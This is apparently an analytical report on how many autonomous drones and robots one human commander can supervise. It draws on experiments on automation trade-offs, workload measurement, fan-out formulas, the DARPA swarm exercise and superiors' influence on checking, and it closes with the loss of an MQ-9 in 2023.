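A later experiment found something similar for weapons. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets in a flight simulation. The people flying responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to fire than when everything was automated. The paper therefore favours leaving weapon release to pilots on grounds of performance alone. The result also means that taking a task away from people does not automatically improve their monitoring of everything else.

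### More automation, harder recovery

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, discusses a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of them co-wrote that meta-analysis. Degree of automation (DOA) is higher when software does more of a given step or takes on later steps. The steps, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

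The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome, with ties where a difference was not statistically significant. It then compared the automation ranking with each outcome ranking using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The figures here are averages across experiments.

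| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helps while it works and makes recovery harder when it stops. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for awareness and workload are less consistent. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Workload increased strongly in two experiments. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, awareness and recovery both declined (a tau of −0.84 for each) while workload ratings did not change, so a person can lose awareness without gaining spare capacity.

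The trade-off seemed steepest where software moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six measured recovery. The result has still become an influential argument for leaving the choice of action to people, and it fits the idea that choosing keeps them mentally active.

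Ranks also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how many seconds or errors a further step of automation will add. And it measured recovery after a complete breakdown, which people can hardly overlook, whereas a commander faces a harder problem when software keeps running but gives wrong results.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people controlled four uncrewed aircraft. Participants whose software acted unless they vetoed it scored highest on noticing and understanding events, yet they wrongly destroyed more targets than people with less automation. Evidently, people can understand what is happening and still not question the software. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated cars as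 mixed, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

### How researchers measure workload

The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the weighted version, they also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the weights add up to 15:

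Overall workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

The questionnaire is cheap and easy to use, but people can answer it only after the task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it unsuitable for adjusting a system in real time (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*). A single score for a whole mission can also hide a short peak in workload.

Another approach is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow responses suggest the main job leaves little spare capacity. This can reveal a peak in workload during the mission, but the extra task adds to the load, and some people will ignore it. A researcher can avoid this by timing something the commander has to do anyway, such as answering routine radio calls.

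Researchers also record physiological signals, including brain activity, variations in the time between heartbeats, and pupil size. They can record these continuously without asking the commander questions. However, pupils also react to light, and heart rate may change because of fear or climbing stairs.

Workload measures can disagree because some record how hard the work felt, others how much capacity was left, and others how the body responded. The results are most misleading when a commander has dropped a task. A commander who has stopped checking the aircraft may feel comfortable, answer the radio promptly and have a steady pulse.

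A high workload score can be a good sign. In an experiment with one to four simulated uncrewed aircraft, Chen and colleagues report that when the software was 95% reliable, participants who had to approve its actions felt a higher workload than those who could only veto them, because they were double-checking the software. The approval version also produced the best awareness and the most efficient missions. Choosing the version with the lower workload score would therefore have meant choosing less checking. In a follow-up experiment, workload ratings rose with time pressure under the veto version but stayed about level under the approval version, so the approval version can't be relied on to produce the higher score.

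To find out whether a commander is monitoring the machine, a reviewer should therefore count how many of its errors the commander catches.

### When drones join or leave a swarm

Hunt and colleagues studied how a change in the number of drones affects the person watching them. Participants recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared two to four seconds into each clip. The participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Because software could often flag a real loss, the researchers used the disappearance only to test how much a person can keep track of.

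In the first study, 16 participants watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm grew by two drones, shrank by two or stayed the same size. These changes had little effect on accuracy. But compared with their ratings for a swarm that had stayed at a given size, people rated their workload the same or lower when a swarm had just grown to that size, and the same or higher when it had just shrunk to it. The researchers call the first effect "easing in" and the second "workload residue". They suggest that the effort of watching a bigger swarm lingers after it shrinks.

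The second study had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16 drones. A change of four affected workload ratings much as a change of two had. With a change of eight, the effects on workload largely disappeared. Accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases with changes of both eight and 12. Participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting, but their average surprise ratings were modest, about 2.3 out of 5 for increases and 1.9 for decreases.

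The accuracy results matter most for a commander. If another operator loses contact and eight drones arrive at once, the commander may miss things without reporting a higher workload than usual for a swarm of that size.

The explanation for the workload ratings is more doubtful. The researchers had predicted that bigger jumps would move ratings further from the level for an unchanged swarm, but the ratings moved closer to it. They attribute this to a shock that resets the person's mental state, but they did not measure this directly. People might instead choose a number close to their previous rating when a swarm has barely changed, and reconsider when the change is obvious. That would produce the same pattern without lingering effort. The samples were small, and the researchers compare averages without reporting significance tests.

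They suggest adding drones gradually and using larger changes to clear the residue. Adding drones gradually seems sensible, but deliberately making a large change does not, at least when the number of drones is going up, because that was when accuracy fell.

### Watching ground vehicles and drones

Wang and colleagues compared the monitoring of a self-driving ground vehicle with that of a drone. Their 18 participants were postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University, aged 24 to 35. In each trial, the simulated vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds before a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on it at 15 metres per second. These threats could approach the ground vehicle from eight positions, all at the same level, and the drone from 14 positions at three heights.

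Participants used screens with four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each threat was, or both. They pressed a key when they felt ready and reported the number, positions and order of the threats. They then rated their awareness and filled in the NASA-TLX. Each person did three trials in each of six conditions. The awareness score is the sum of a person's ratings for understanding and available attention, minus their ratings for the demands of the situation.

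| Vehicle and display | Awareness | Demand | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, screens only | 21.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Ground, vest only | 23.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Ground, both | 25.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Drone, screens only | 16.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Drone, both | 21.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

Participants had lower awareness and a higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the ground vehicle. They reported devoting more attention to the drone but understood the situation less. The difference doesn't measure how much harder drones are to monitor in general, because the drone trials had more threat positions and a more complicated vibration code.

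The vest raised awareness scores without a significant increase in workload, but an experiment with 18 people had little chance of detecting a small increase. The awareness scores may also be unreliable because people rated themselves. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such ratings reflected confidence more than knowledge. Participants rated their awareness higher with the screens switched off than with the screens alone. They may have been better informed, or they may have felt less confused because they had fewer signals to interpret. Only the vest and screens together significantly improved ratings of understanding over screens alone.

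Workload ratings correlated positively with demand ratings in all six conditions, at 0.55 to 0.90. The researchers see this as evidence of a stable link between workload and awareness, but the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. In an earlier study of control-room operators, ratings of demand and available attention belonged to the same statistical factor as the main NASA-TLX scales, while ratings of understanding belonged to a separate one. An evaluator assessing whether a commander grasps the situation should therefore look at understanding separately.

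The experiment also did not test whether people notice threats, which is the part of the job that suffers most from other tasks. A tone announced every hazard, and the participants had no other tasks and no time limit. The experiment therefore measured how well people assess a threat once they know about it, but a busy commander may not notice the threat at all.

### Is there a fixed overload line?

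A fixed threshold, such as the 60 used in the 2011 Predator model, is useful for comparing designs, but there is little reason to think that monitoring goes from safe to failing at exactly that point. Donmez and colleagues found that people switched attention more slowly at high utilisation, which suggests that part of the harm occurs before anyone runs out of time.

The limit on swarm size would also have to vary. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one manageable size, and their results indicate that the limit also depends on recent history, since people rated the same number of drones differently depending on how many they had just been watching.

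Brady and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that people's performance with automation depends partly on their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Which of two designs works better can also depend on the person. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, false alarms did more harm to people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, while missed alarms did more harm to those who rated themselves poor at it.

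A limit on the number of aircraft is more realistic when it is set for one crew and one kind of mission. If a crew catches most of the software's errors with three aircraft but only half with four, its commander has good reason to refuse a fourth.

### Too little to do, then too much

Monitoring also gets worse when there is little else to do. Brady and colleagues report that boredom is common among drone operators. It is hard to study because an experiment may need hours of inactivity to produce it. One experiment that induced boredom found more distraction and slower reactions.

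In the 1993 experiment, people who only had to monitor did very well, but the sessions were short. A commander on a long night watch with no other duties might do much worse, so removing all other tasks would be a poor way to protect monitoring. Brady and colleagues note that pilots often switch to a lower level of automation to stay alert when they have little to do.

Several studies in the same review also found that monitoring worsened after a sudden fall in workload, and another found the same after a sudden rise. A commander may therefore miss an error just after a firefight ends. However, Hunt and colleagues cite research on drone control in which people performed better with a varying workload than with a constant one. A gradual or expected change is probably easier to handle than an abrupt one, but these studies do not establish this.

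A sudden shift from quiet to crisis combines both dangers because attention has often drifted by the time a rare hazard requires quick action, as Wang and colleagues point out. With the 45-second status checks from the earlier example, catching up on four aircraft would take three minutes even without interruptions. Adaptive automation, software that takes over more work as the load rises, could free some of that time, but it would also change what the commander has to catch up on.

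### From students to trained commanders

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public. Of the 18 in the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three tested experts in realistic simulations. The trade-off looked much the same with the experts, but three experiments are too few to be sure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The operators carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

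Wickens and colleagues disagreed. Their best objection is that the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the software kept working. A working aid ought to help people deal with a broken valve, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the aid itself is wrong. They also objected that awareness was measured by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that each condition had only eight crews. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased.

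These objections weaken the nuclear study, but they do not show that the trade-off affects experts as much as students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open. Jamieson and Skraaning argue elsewhere that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce from simple experiments how people will perform in complex systems. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any particular number from the laboratory, but a weaker reason to expect experts to escape the effect altogether, because experts too can look at only one thing at a time and have limited memory.

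Other research suggests that expertise is not enough to ensure good monitoring. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency among both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Chen and colleagues review two studies of pilots. In one, pilots noticed only about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. In the other, they detected one of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated system.

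Trained commanders have advantages over students. They know where their system tends to fail, can decide in advance which tasks to postpone, and often have a crew to share the work. But they may be tired or under fire, and they may go months without seeing a serious software error. Experiments usually pack several failures into one session, so participants soon learn to expect more. Laboratory results could therefore overstate the problem for some commanders and understate it for others.

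Requiring a commander's approval does not necessarily restore the check on automation. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which an automated system needed pilots' consent before it acted. Under time pressure, the pilots often struggled to spot conflicts before consenting, especially when the system did more than they had expected.

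## How many autonomous systems can one commander supervise?

Published answers range from one to more than 100. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one operator controlled 1 to 12 uncrewed aircraft. In 2023, a team funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that one person could command a swarm of 100 robots. Much of the gap comes from differences in how often each machine needed human attention and how many other people were helping.

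### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. *Neglect time* is how long the person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to bring it back up to that level. The basic formula, which researchers developed for ground robots, is:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

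Suppose a drone can fly for five minutes before it needs a new route, and the commander takes one minute to assign it. While the first drone flies alone, the commander can deal with five others, so the fan-out is six.

But a commander with six of these drones has no time for anything else, because each drone takes up one minute in every six, which brings utilisation to 100%. In the earlier ten-minute example, radio calls and headquarters took up 40% of the commander's time. The other 60% would be enough for only three drones.

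The formula also assumes that the machines need help one after another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single robot, that ten robot arms learning manual tasks would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. For the task that needed the least help, the basic formula would allow one person to supervise more than 100 robots. The researchers warn that these averages don't limit how many robots could need help at once or how long they would wait. They suggest pausing a robot until the person is free, which is fine in a laboratory, but a drone paused near enemy air defences could be shot down.

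### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits one minute for attention, the commander can supervise three drones instead of six (5 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3.5). The paper's equation also shows the time a drone waits while the operator decides what to do, but interaction time already includes this, so adding it would count it twice.

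The added waiting time arises because a drone may have to queue while the commander helps another one, or because the commander may not realise that it needs help. To measure both delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, including nine military officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences while also answering questions from a simulated superior. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each did one session with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

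Queueing waits averaged 35 seconds, while waits due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out, the number of systems one operator can control, by 36% with the software that fired automatically and by up to 67% with other versions.

The researchers counted a wait as lost awareness only if the participant was not working on anything else, so the longest delays happened when people apparently had time to help. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. Participants who used it became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even four drones.

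Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The revised formula is also circular, because the waiting time it uses depends on the number of drones. Waits measured with four drones would probably be too long for a commander with two and too short for a commander with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

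In an earlier experiment, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked operators to retarget 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, and found that they performed significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Mitchell cite this study, among others, as evidence that performance drops significantly once utilisation exceeds 70%.

The 70% figure is only a rule of thumb, but it greatly affects fan-out. A commander who spends one minute in six on each drone could supervise four without exceeding 70%. If radio calls and headquarters already take 40% of the commander's time, the limit falls to one drone, even before counting any waiting time.

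### One commander and a swarm of 100 robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme held six field exercises in mock towns at military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the real vehicles. The team planned the mission beforehand, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also order tactics, such as surveying a building, as the mission went on. Software normally chose suitable drones and ground robots, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to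 a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

Usually only one person gave the swarm its orders, but many others helped. They set up the vehicles, acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. One helper walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the simulated enemy had knocked out. A team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. A mission commander would normally have to make many of those tactical choices and answer the radio.

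The 100 vehicles were not necessarily all moving at once, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemy knocked out many vehicles early on. On 16 November, the commander started with 91 real vehicles, later added 30 simulated ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles. The largest swarm had 190 vehicles, of which 50 were simulated and 110 were deployed, but two commanders shared it.

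### How often the swarm commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of several kinds of workload, which the researchers combined into an overall score. They counted scores of 60 or more as overload. IMPRINT, whose models they had used to train the networks, has the same threshold.

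The biggest gap was in visual workload, which the researchers could not measure because the commander could not wear an eye tracker with the headset. They used an average value from a model of a person supervising one drone, so the score could not rise when the commander suddenly had more to look at, although looking was a large part of the job. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and some speech data were missing. Stress probably raised some scores by increasing heart rate and breathing.

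| Period | Workload estimates | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 recorded shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 to 14:00 shift | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

Adams and colleagues report that 3.2% of the estimates showed overload, apparently because they divided the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones instead of by the total. The difference is trivial. It would be more misleading to say that the commanders were overloaded for 3% of mission time, because the estimates add up to about 17 of the 22.5 hours of shifts with data collection and include periods when the network was down and no vehicles were moving. The share during active operations was probably higher.

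Overload came in bursts. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, while the commander was trying to give orders despite repeated system failures. The longest on 16 November lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which had been knocked out and which needed new batteries. This is worrying because a commander who is overloaded just by finding out what the machines are doing has little chance of noticing a subtle mistake.

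Choosing individual vehicles by hand was a common cause of high workload. In some shifts, the software could not reliably tell real drones from simulated ones, so one commander had to select the simulated ones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety spotters. Vehicles that blocked each other's paths also created work. On 16 November, the commander intervened earlier than usual because visitors were watching.

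Network failures also caused problems. At one point, they left the vehicles' reported positions at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept sending orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Both commanders also said that talking to teammates added to their workload, and one singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

### Does completing the mission show that the commander was in control?

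For the visitors' day, success meant getting every working vehicle to the launch area, launching them all immediately and keeping them busy for 30 minutes. Missions generally involved gathering intelligence, then finding and securing a high-value target. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but did not measure how many software errors the commanders caught.

The commanders did notice some failures. When drones began falling in high wind, one commander tried to recall the others of that model as soon as the display was working again. But a falling drone is much easier to notice than one that has identified the wrong target with high confidence.

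The exercise also made identification unusually easy. Printed tags stood in for enemies, bystanders and explosives, and the software looked up what each tag meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and give the commander more work.

A completed mission does not show that the commander would have caught a serious error. If one drone searches the wrong building, another may still find the target. There may also have been no serious error to catch. If the software makes one in 5% of shifts, there is a 54% chance of getting through 12 shifts without any. In that case, a commander who never checked the software would have the same record as one who checked it carefully.

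Both commanders had also worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system, so they knew its weaknesses far better than an officer just out of a training course would. The exercise is good evidence that an expert with a large team can keep a swarm busy, but it provides little evidence on whether an ordinary mission commander could catch the swarm's mistakes.

### Delivery drones and firefighting drones

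Civilian research helps to explain why one person might manage 100 drones in one job and struggle with ten in another. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration by the university drone-safety consortium ASSURE, compares two jobs. In the first, a supervisor monitors up to 100 delivery drones that fly independently. In the second, a supervisor manages up to 11 drones that work together to start controlled fires along a ridge, some dropping burning spheres and others watching the fire.

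The firefighting supervisor has nearly twice as many different tasks as the delivery supervisor, even with about a tenth as many drones. Much of the extra work comes from coordination. A delivery drone that turns back affects mainly its own delivery, but a change by one firefighting drone may require changes by the others and a conversation with people on the ground.

The consortium's experiments used computer models of a supervisor, with no human participants. For delivery drones, the researchers ran the model 8,875 times without disruptions and 11,700 times with unexpected events. The number of drones often had one of the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small. This partly reflects the researchers' assumption that workload grows logarithmically with the number of drones, so each extra drone adds less than the one before. They had found no suitable human data for large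 fleets.

The results for unexpected events are more useful. When a drone lost its control link, the supervisor's workload rose only slightly if a specialist took over immediately, but more if the supervisor had to handle the problem. An emergency in the airspace reduced workload overall, because the affected drones landed and left fewer to watch. An unexpected event can therefore raise or lower a supervisor's workload, depending on the procedure. The consortium dropped a planned experiment with human operators to do more modelling, so these findings still need testing on people.

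Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots on the delivery company Wing's own simulator and operating display. The pilots supervised either 25 to 30 drones or 80 to 100 in hour-long sessions. They had to watch for approaching crewed aircraft and pause operations when the weather turned bad. The larger fleet did not significantly change overall workload, and the pilots' situational awareness was good to very good.

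This result is too weak to debunk the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, though the researchers say it does. Only six pilots supervised the larger fleet, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. All six did so in their second session, when practice may have made the work easier. The pilots also did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that one decision can cover many drones. Wing's drones handle most problems themselves, and when the weather changes, a pilot can pause the whole operation, whether it has 30 drones or 100. The fan-out formula, by contrast, is based on each machine needing its own share of the pilot's time. A commander could likewise recall an entire swarm with one decision, but could not check 100 proposed targets that way.

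### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot has much less spare time than a delivery supervisor, and recent trials have used only one uncrewed wingman per pilot. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, in October 2026. The pilot gave broad orders, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The US Air Force has not disclosed the specific manoeuvres or tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

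The controls matter as well as the drone's autonomy. In a late-2025 trial, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone with a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a vice president of General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, has acknowledged that using a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard. A February 2026 trial replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reports that the pilot ordered the MQ-20 to fly patrols, change its route and respond to simulated threats.

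Other demonstrations removed much of the pilot's normal work. An F-35 pilot in a jet on the ground commanded an airborne MQ-20 during a three-and-a-half-hour flight, according to Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*. In another test, one person on the ground controlled a YFQ-42A for four hours, as Oxford (2026) reports in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*. These tests show that the radio links and software work, but not how well a pilot in combat could supervise the drone. The Air Force and the companies do not appear to have published figures on pilots' workload or how many drone errors the pilots caught.

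An older computer model gives a higher estimate. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, used IMPRINT to simulate a pilot with uncrewed wingmen in air combat. The model predicted that the pilot could command up to three drones as well as their own aircraft against four enemies with an acceptable workload. Workload peaked during heavy communication, and Andrews warns that pilots may communicate late or badly during a fight, which is also when a drone is most likely to need a decision.

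In fan-out terms, the pilot's own aircraft has almost no neglect time in combat. If flying and fighting take 80% of the pilot's time, a drone that needs one minute in every six takes most of the rest. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready uncrewed wingmen by 2032, so it will need to find out how many a pilot can supervise in real combat.

### What a limit should specify

The number of machines matters, but a limit based on it alone would be too strict for some missions and dangerously loose for others. The type of task can change how many machines one person can supervise, even in similar experiments. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a Coventry University study, separated watching automated road vehicles from intervening to help them. Its researchers had 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated vehicles. In *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*,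 published by IoT M2M Council, one of the researchers recommends five. A supervisor who also had to solve the vehicles' problems would have less time to watch them.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six professional pilots with up to 15 simulated building-inspection drones. The pilots could control and supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more, they increasingly waited for the system to alert them to problems. That may be acceptable if the alerts are reliable, but a commander who relies on them will miss any error the software does not recognise.

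The rate of unexpected events matters even when the number of machines stays the same. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, every participant supervised four drones, but waits caused by queueing and lost awareness were significantly longer with 13 replanning events than with seven. In the example at the start, cutting the neglect time from five minutes to two and a half reduces the basic fan-out from six to three. In the 2011 Predator model, one person could supervise three quiet aircraft, but only two if one might suddenly become busy. Hunt and colleagues found that small changes in the size of a swarm can also affect how heavy the workload feels.

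Extra people can help, but they need to be coordinated. When two commanders shared the DARPA swarm, one said his workload fell because he trusted his colleague to look after the other half of the town. The other said his rose, partly because he had to explain what he was doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary. Research described at a 2025 meeting hosted by NASA pointed to communication requirements rather than the number of aircraft, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*.

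A useful limit would specify the commander's working conditions as well as the number of systems. For example, an air force might allow a commander to supervise four independent reconnaissance drones if a second officer answers routine radio calls and no more than two drones are likely to need a decision within five minutes. If the second officer leaves, or the drones start proposing targets, the commander should no longer assume that four is safe.

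## How does pressure from superiors change what a commander checks?

Superiors can change what a commander checks without mentioning the checks, because they decide how many machines the commander supervises, how many people help and when the mission has to start. A deadline leaves less time for each check, and questions and requests for reports take up the commander's attention. A direct instruction can replace the commander's own diagnosis of a problem. A staffing decision made a year earlier can remove people who would have done some of the checking.

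Experiments on deadlines, questions and instructions have mostly involved students, nurses and airline pilots. The evidence on staffing comes from military operations, but nobody can repeat those missions with full staffing to compare the results.

### Deadlines

Checking is easy to cut because superiors rarely see it. If a general orders 1,000 targets by Saturday, a targeting cell has plainly failed if it delivers 700, but appears to have succeeded if it delivers 1,000 half-checked ones. Suppose a thorough check takes two hours. Twenty-five analysts, each working ten hours a day, would need eight days to check 1,000 targets. If the order leaves them two days, they can check a quarter of the targets thoroughly or spend 30 minutes on each.

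Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure*, found that people followed an automated aid more often when they had less time to decide. If an aid is right 95% of the time and a hurried person only 80%, the person does better by following it. But 95% is an average, and the aid may do far worse when its data are out of date. More time helps in those cases only if the person spends it on information the aid did not use.

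### Questions from above

In the earlier ten-minute example, three calls from headquarters nearly quadrupled the average time to complete a task. A call can also cause errors after it ends. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports an experiment in which 300 people did a computer task with steps in a fixed order and were occasionally interrupted. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people then did the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. The task was new to the participants, so these rates probably don't apply to a trained pilot. But an emergency checklist is also a fixed sequence, and even a quick question from a superior usually takes longer than 4.4 seconds.

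On the other hand, people may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The researchers counted how often students missed an event because the aid had not flagged it, and how often they followed its advice although more reliable information contradicted it. Students made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

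Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that accountability imposed by the researchers made no clear difference. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots might both check more and feel more accountable.

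The questions a superior asks probably have a large effect on what a commander checks. A superior who asks how many targets are ready rewards the commander for finishing. Asking when someone last looked at a picture of a particular building also takes up the commander's time, but that time goes to checking, because the question can't be answered any other way.

There is little military evidence on this question. Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment included questions from a simulated superior but did not vary them, so it cannot show how much they contributed to the long waits.

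### Instructions that replace the commander's diagnosis

Many armed forces try to limit direct instructions through *mission command*, in which a superior says what the mission has to achieve and leaves the method to the subordinate. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) argues that modern networks undermine this, because a distant general who can see the same picture as a squad may be tempted to direct the squad. The paper relies on history and doctrine rather than measurements. Its argument seems plausible for drone crews too, because a shared display shows a superior where the aircraft is but not that the pilot is halfway through a checklist.

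The best-known experiments on wrong orders come from hospitals. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unfamiliar doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose on a drug's label. Twenty-one were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The experiments differed in several ways, so they don't show whether knowing the drug or talking to colleagues helped more, but a commander under heavy load may lack both relevant knowledge and the chance to consult others.

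In an airline simulator experiment by Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during a landing approach in bad weather. On about a quarter of the flights, the first officer did not take over and the aircraft hit the ground. Some first officers may have hesitated to overrule a higher-ranking captain, and others may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

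None of these experiments put a military commander under a senior officer. Soldiers have a legal duty to obey lawful orders, which could make the effect stronger, but military crews also train to speak up. An accident investigation can at least show how a superior's instructions affected one crew.

### The loss of an MQ-9 in September 2023

On 3 September 2023, the US Air Force lost a $26.1 million MQ-9 Reaper drone at sea in the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes what the accident investigation board found. A launch and recovery crew in Africa launched the aircraft, and an Air National Guard crew in Ohio controlled it during the mission.

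The aircraft was on its way back to Africa when its starter-generator failed. It powers the satellite link, among other things, while a separate alternator powers the electronics that keep the aircraft flying. When the generator fails, batteries keep the link going for a while, which gives the crew time to set an emergency mission that makes the aircraft fly back by itself once the link is lost. The alternator still supplied enough power for the flight to Africa.

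The pilot correctly diagnosed a starter-generator failure but then made many errors with the checklist. One was calculating the remaining flight time as if both power sources had failed, which made a recoverable fault look like an imminent loss.

While the pilot was still working through the checklist, the operations supervisor said to reset the generator. Crews should try a reset only if they have judged the aircraft unrecoverable, so the instruction made the crew less sure what had failed. The crew then decided to crash-land at a forward base. The supervisor told the pilot to climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and reduced its chance of reaching the base on the remaining power. After that, the crew decided to put it down in the water near a US vessel.

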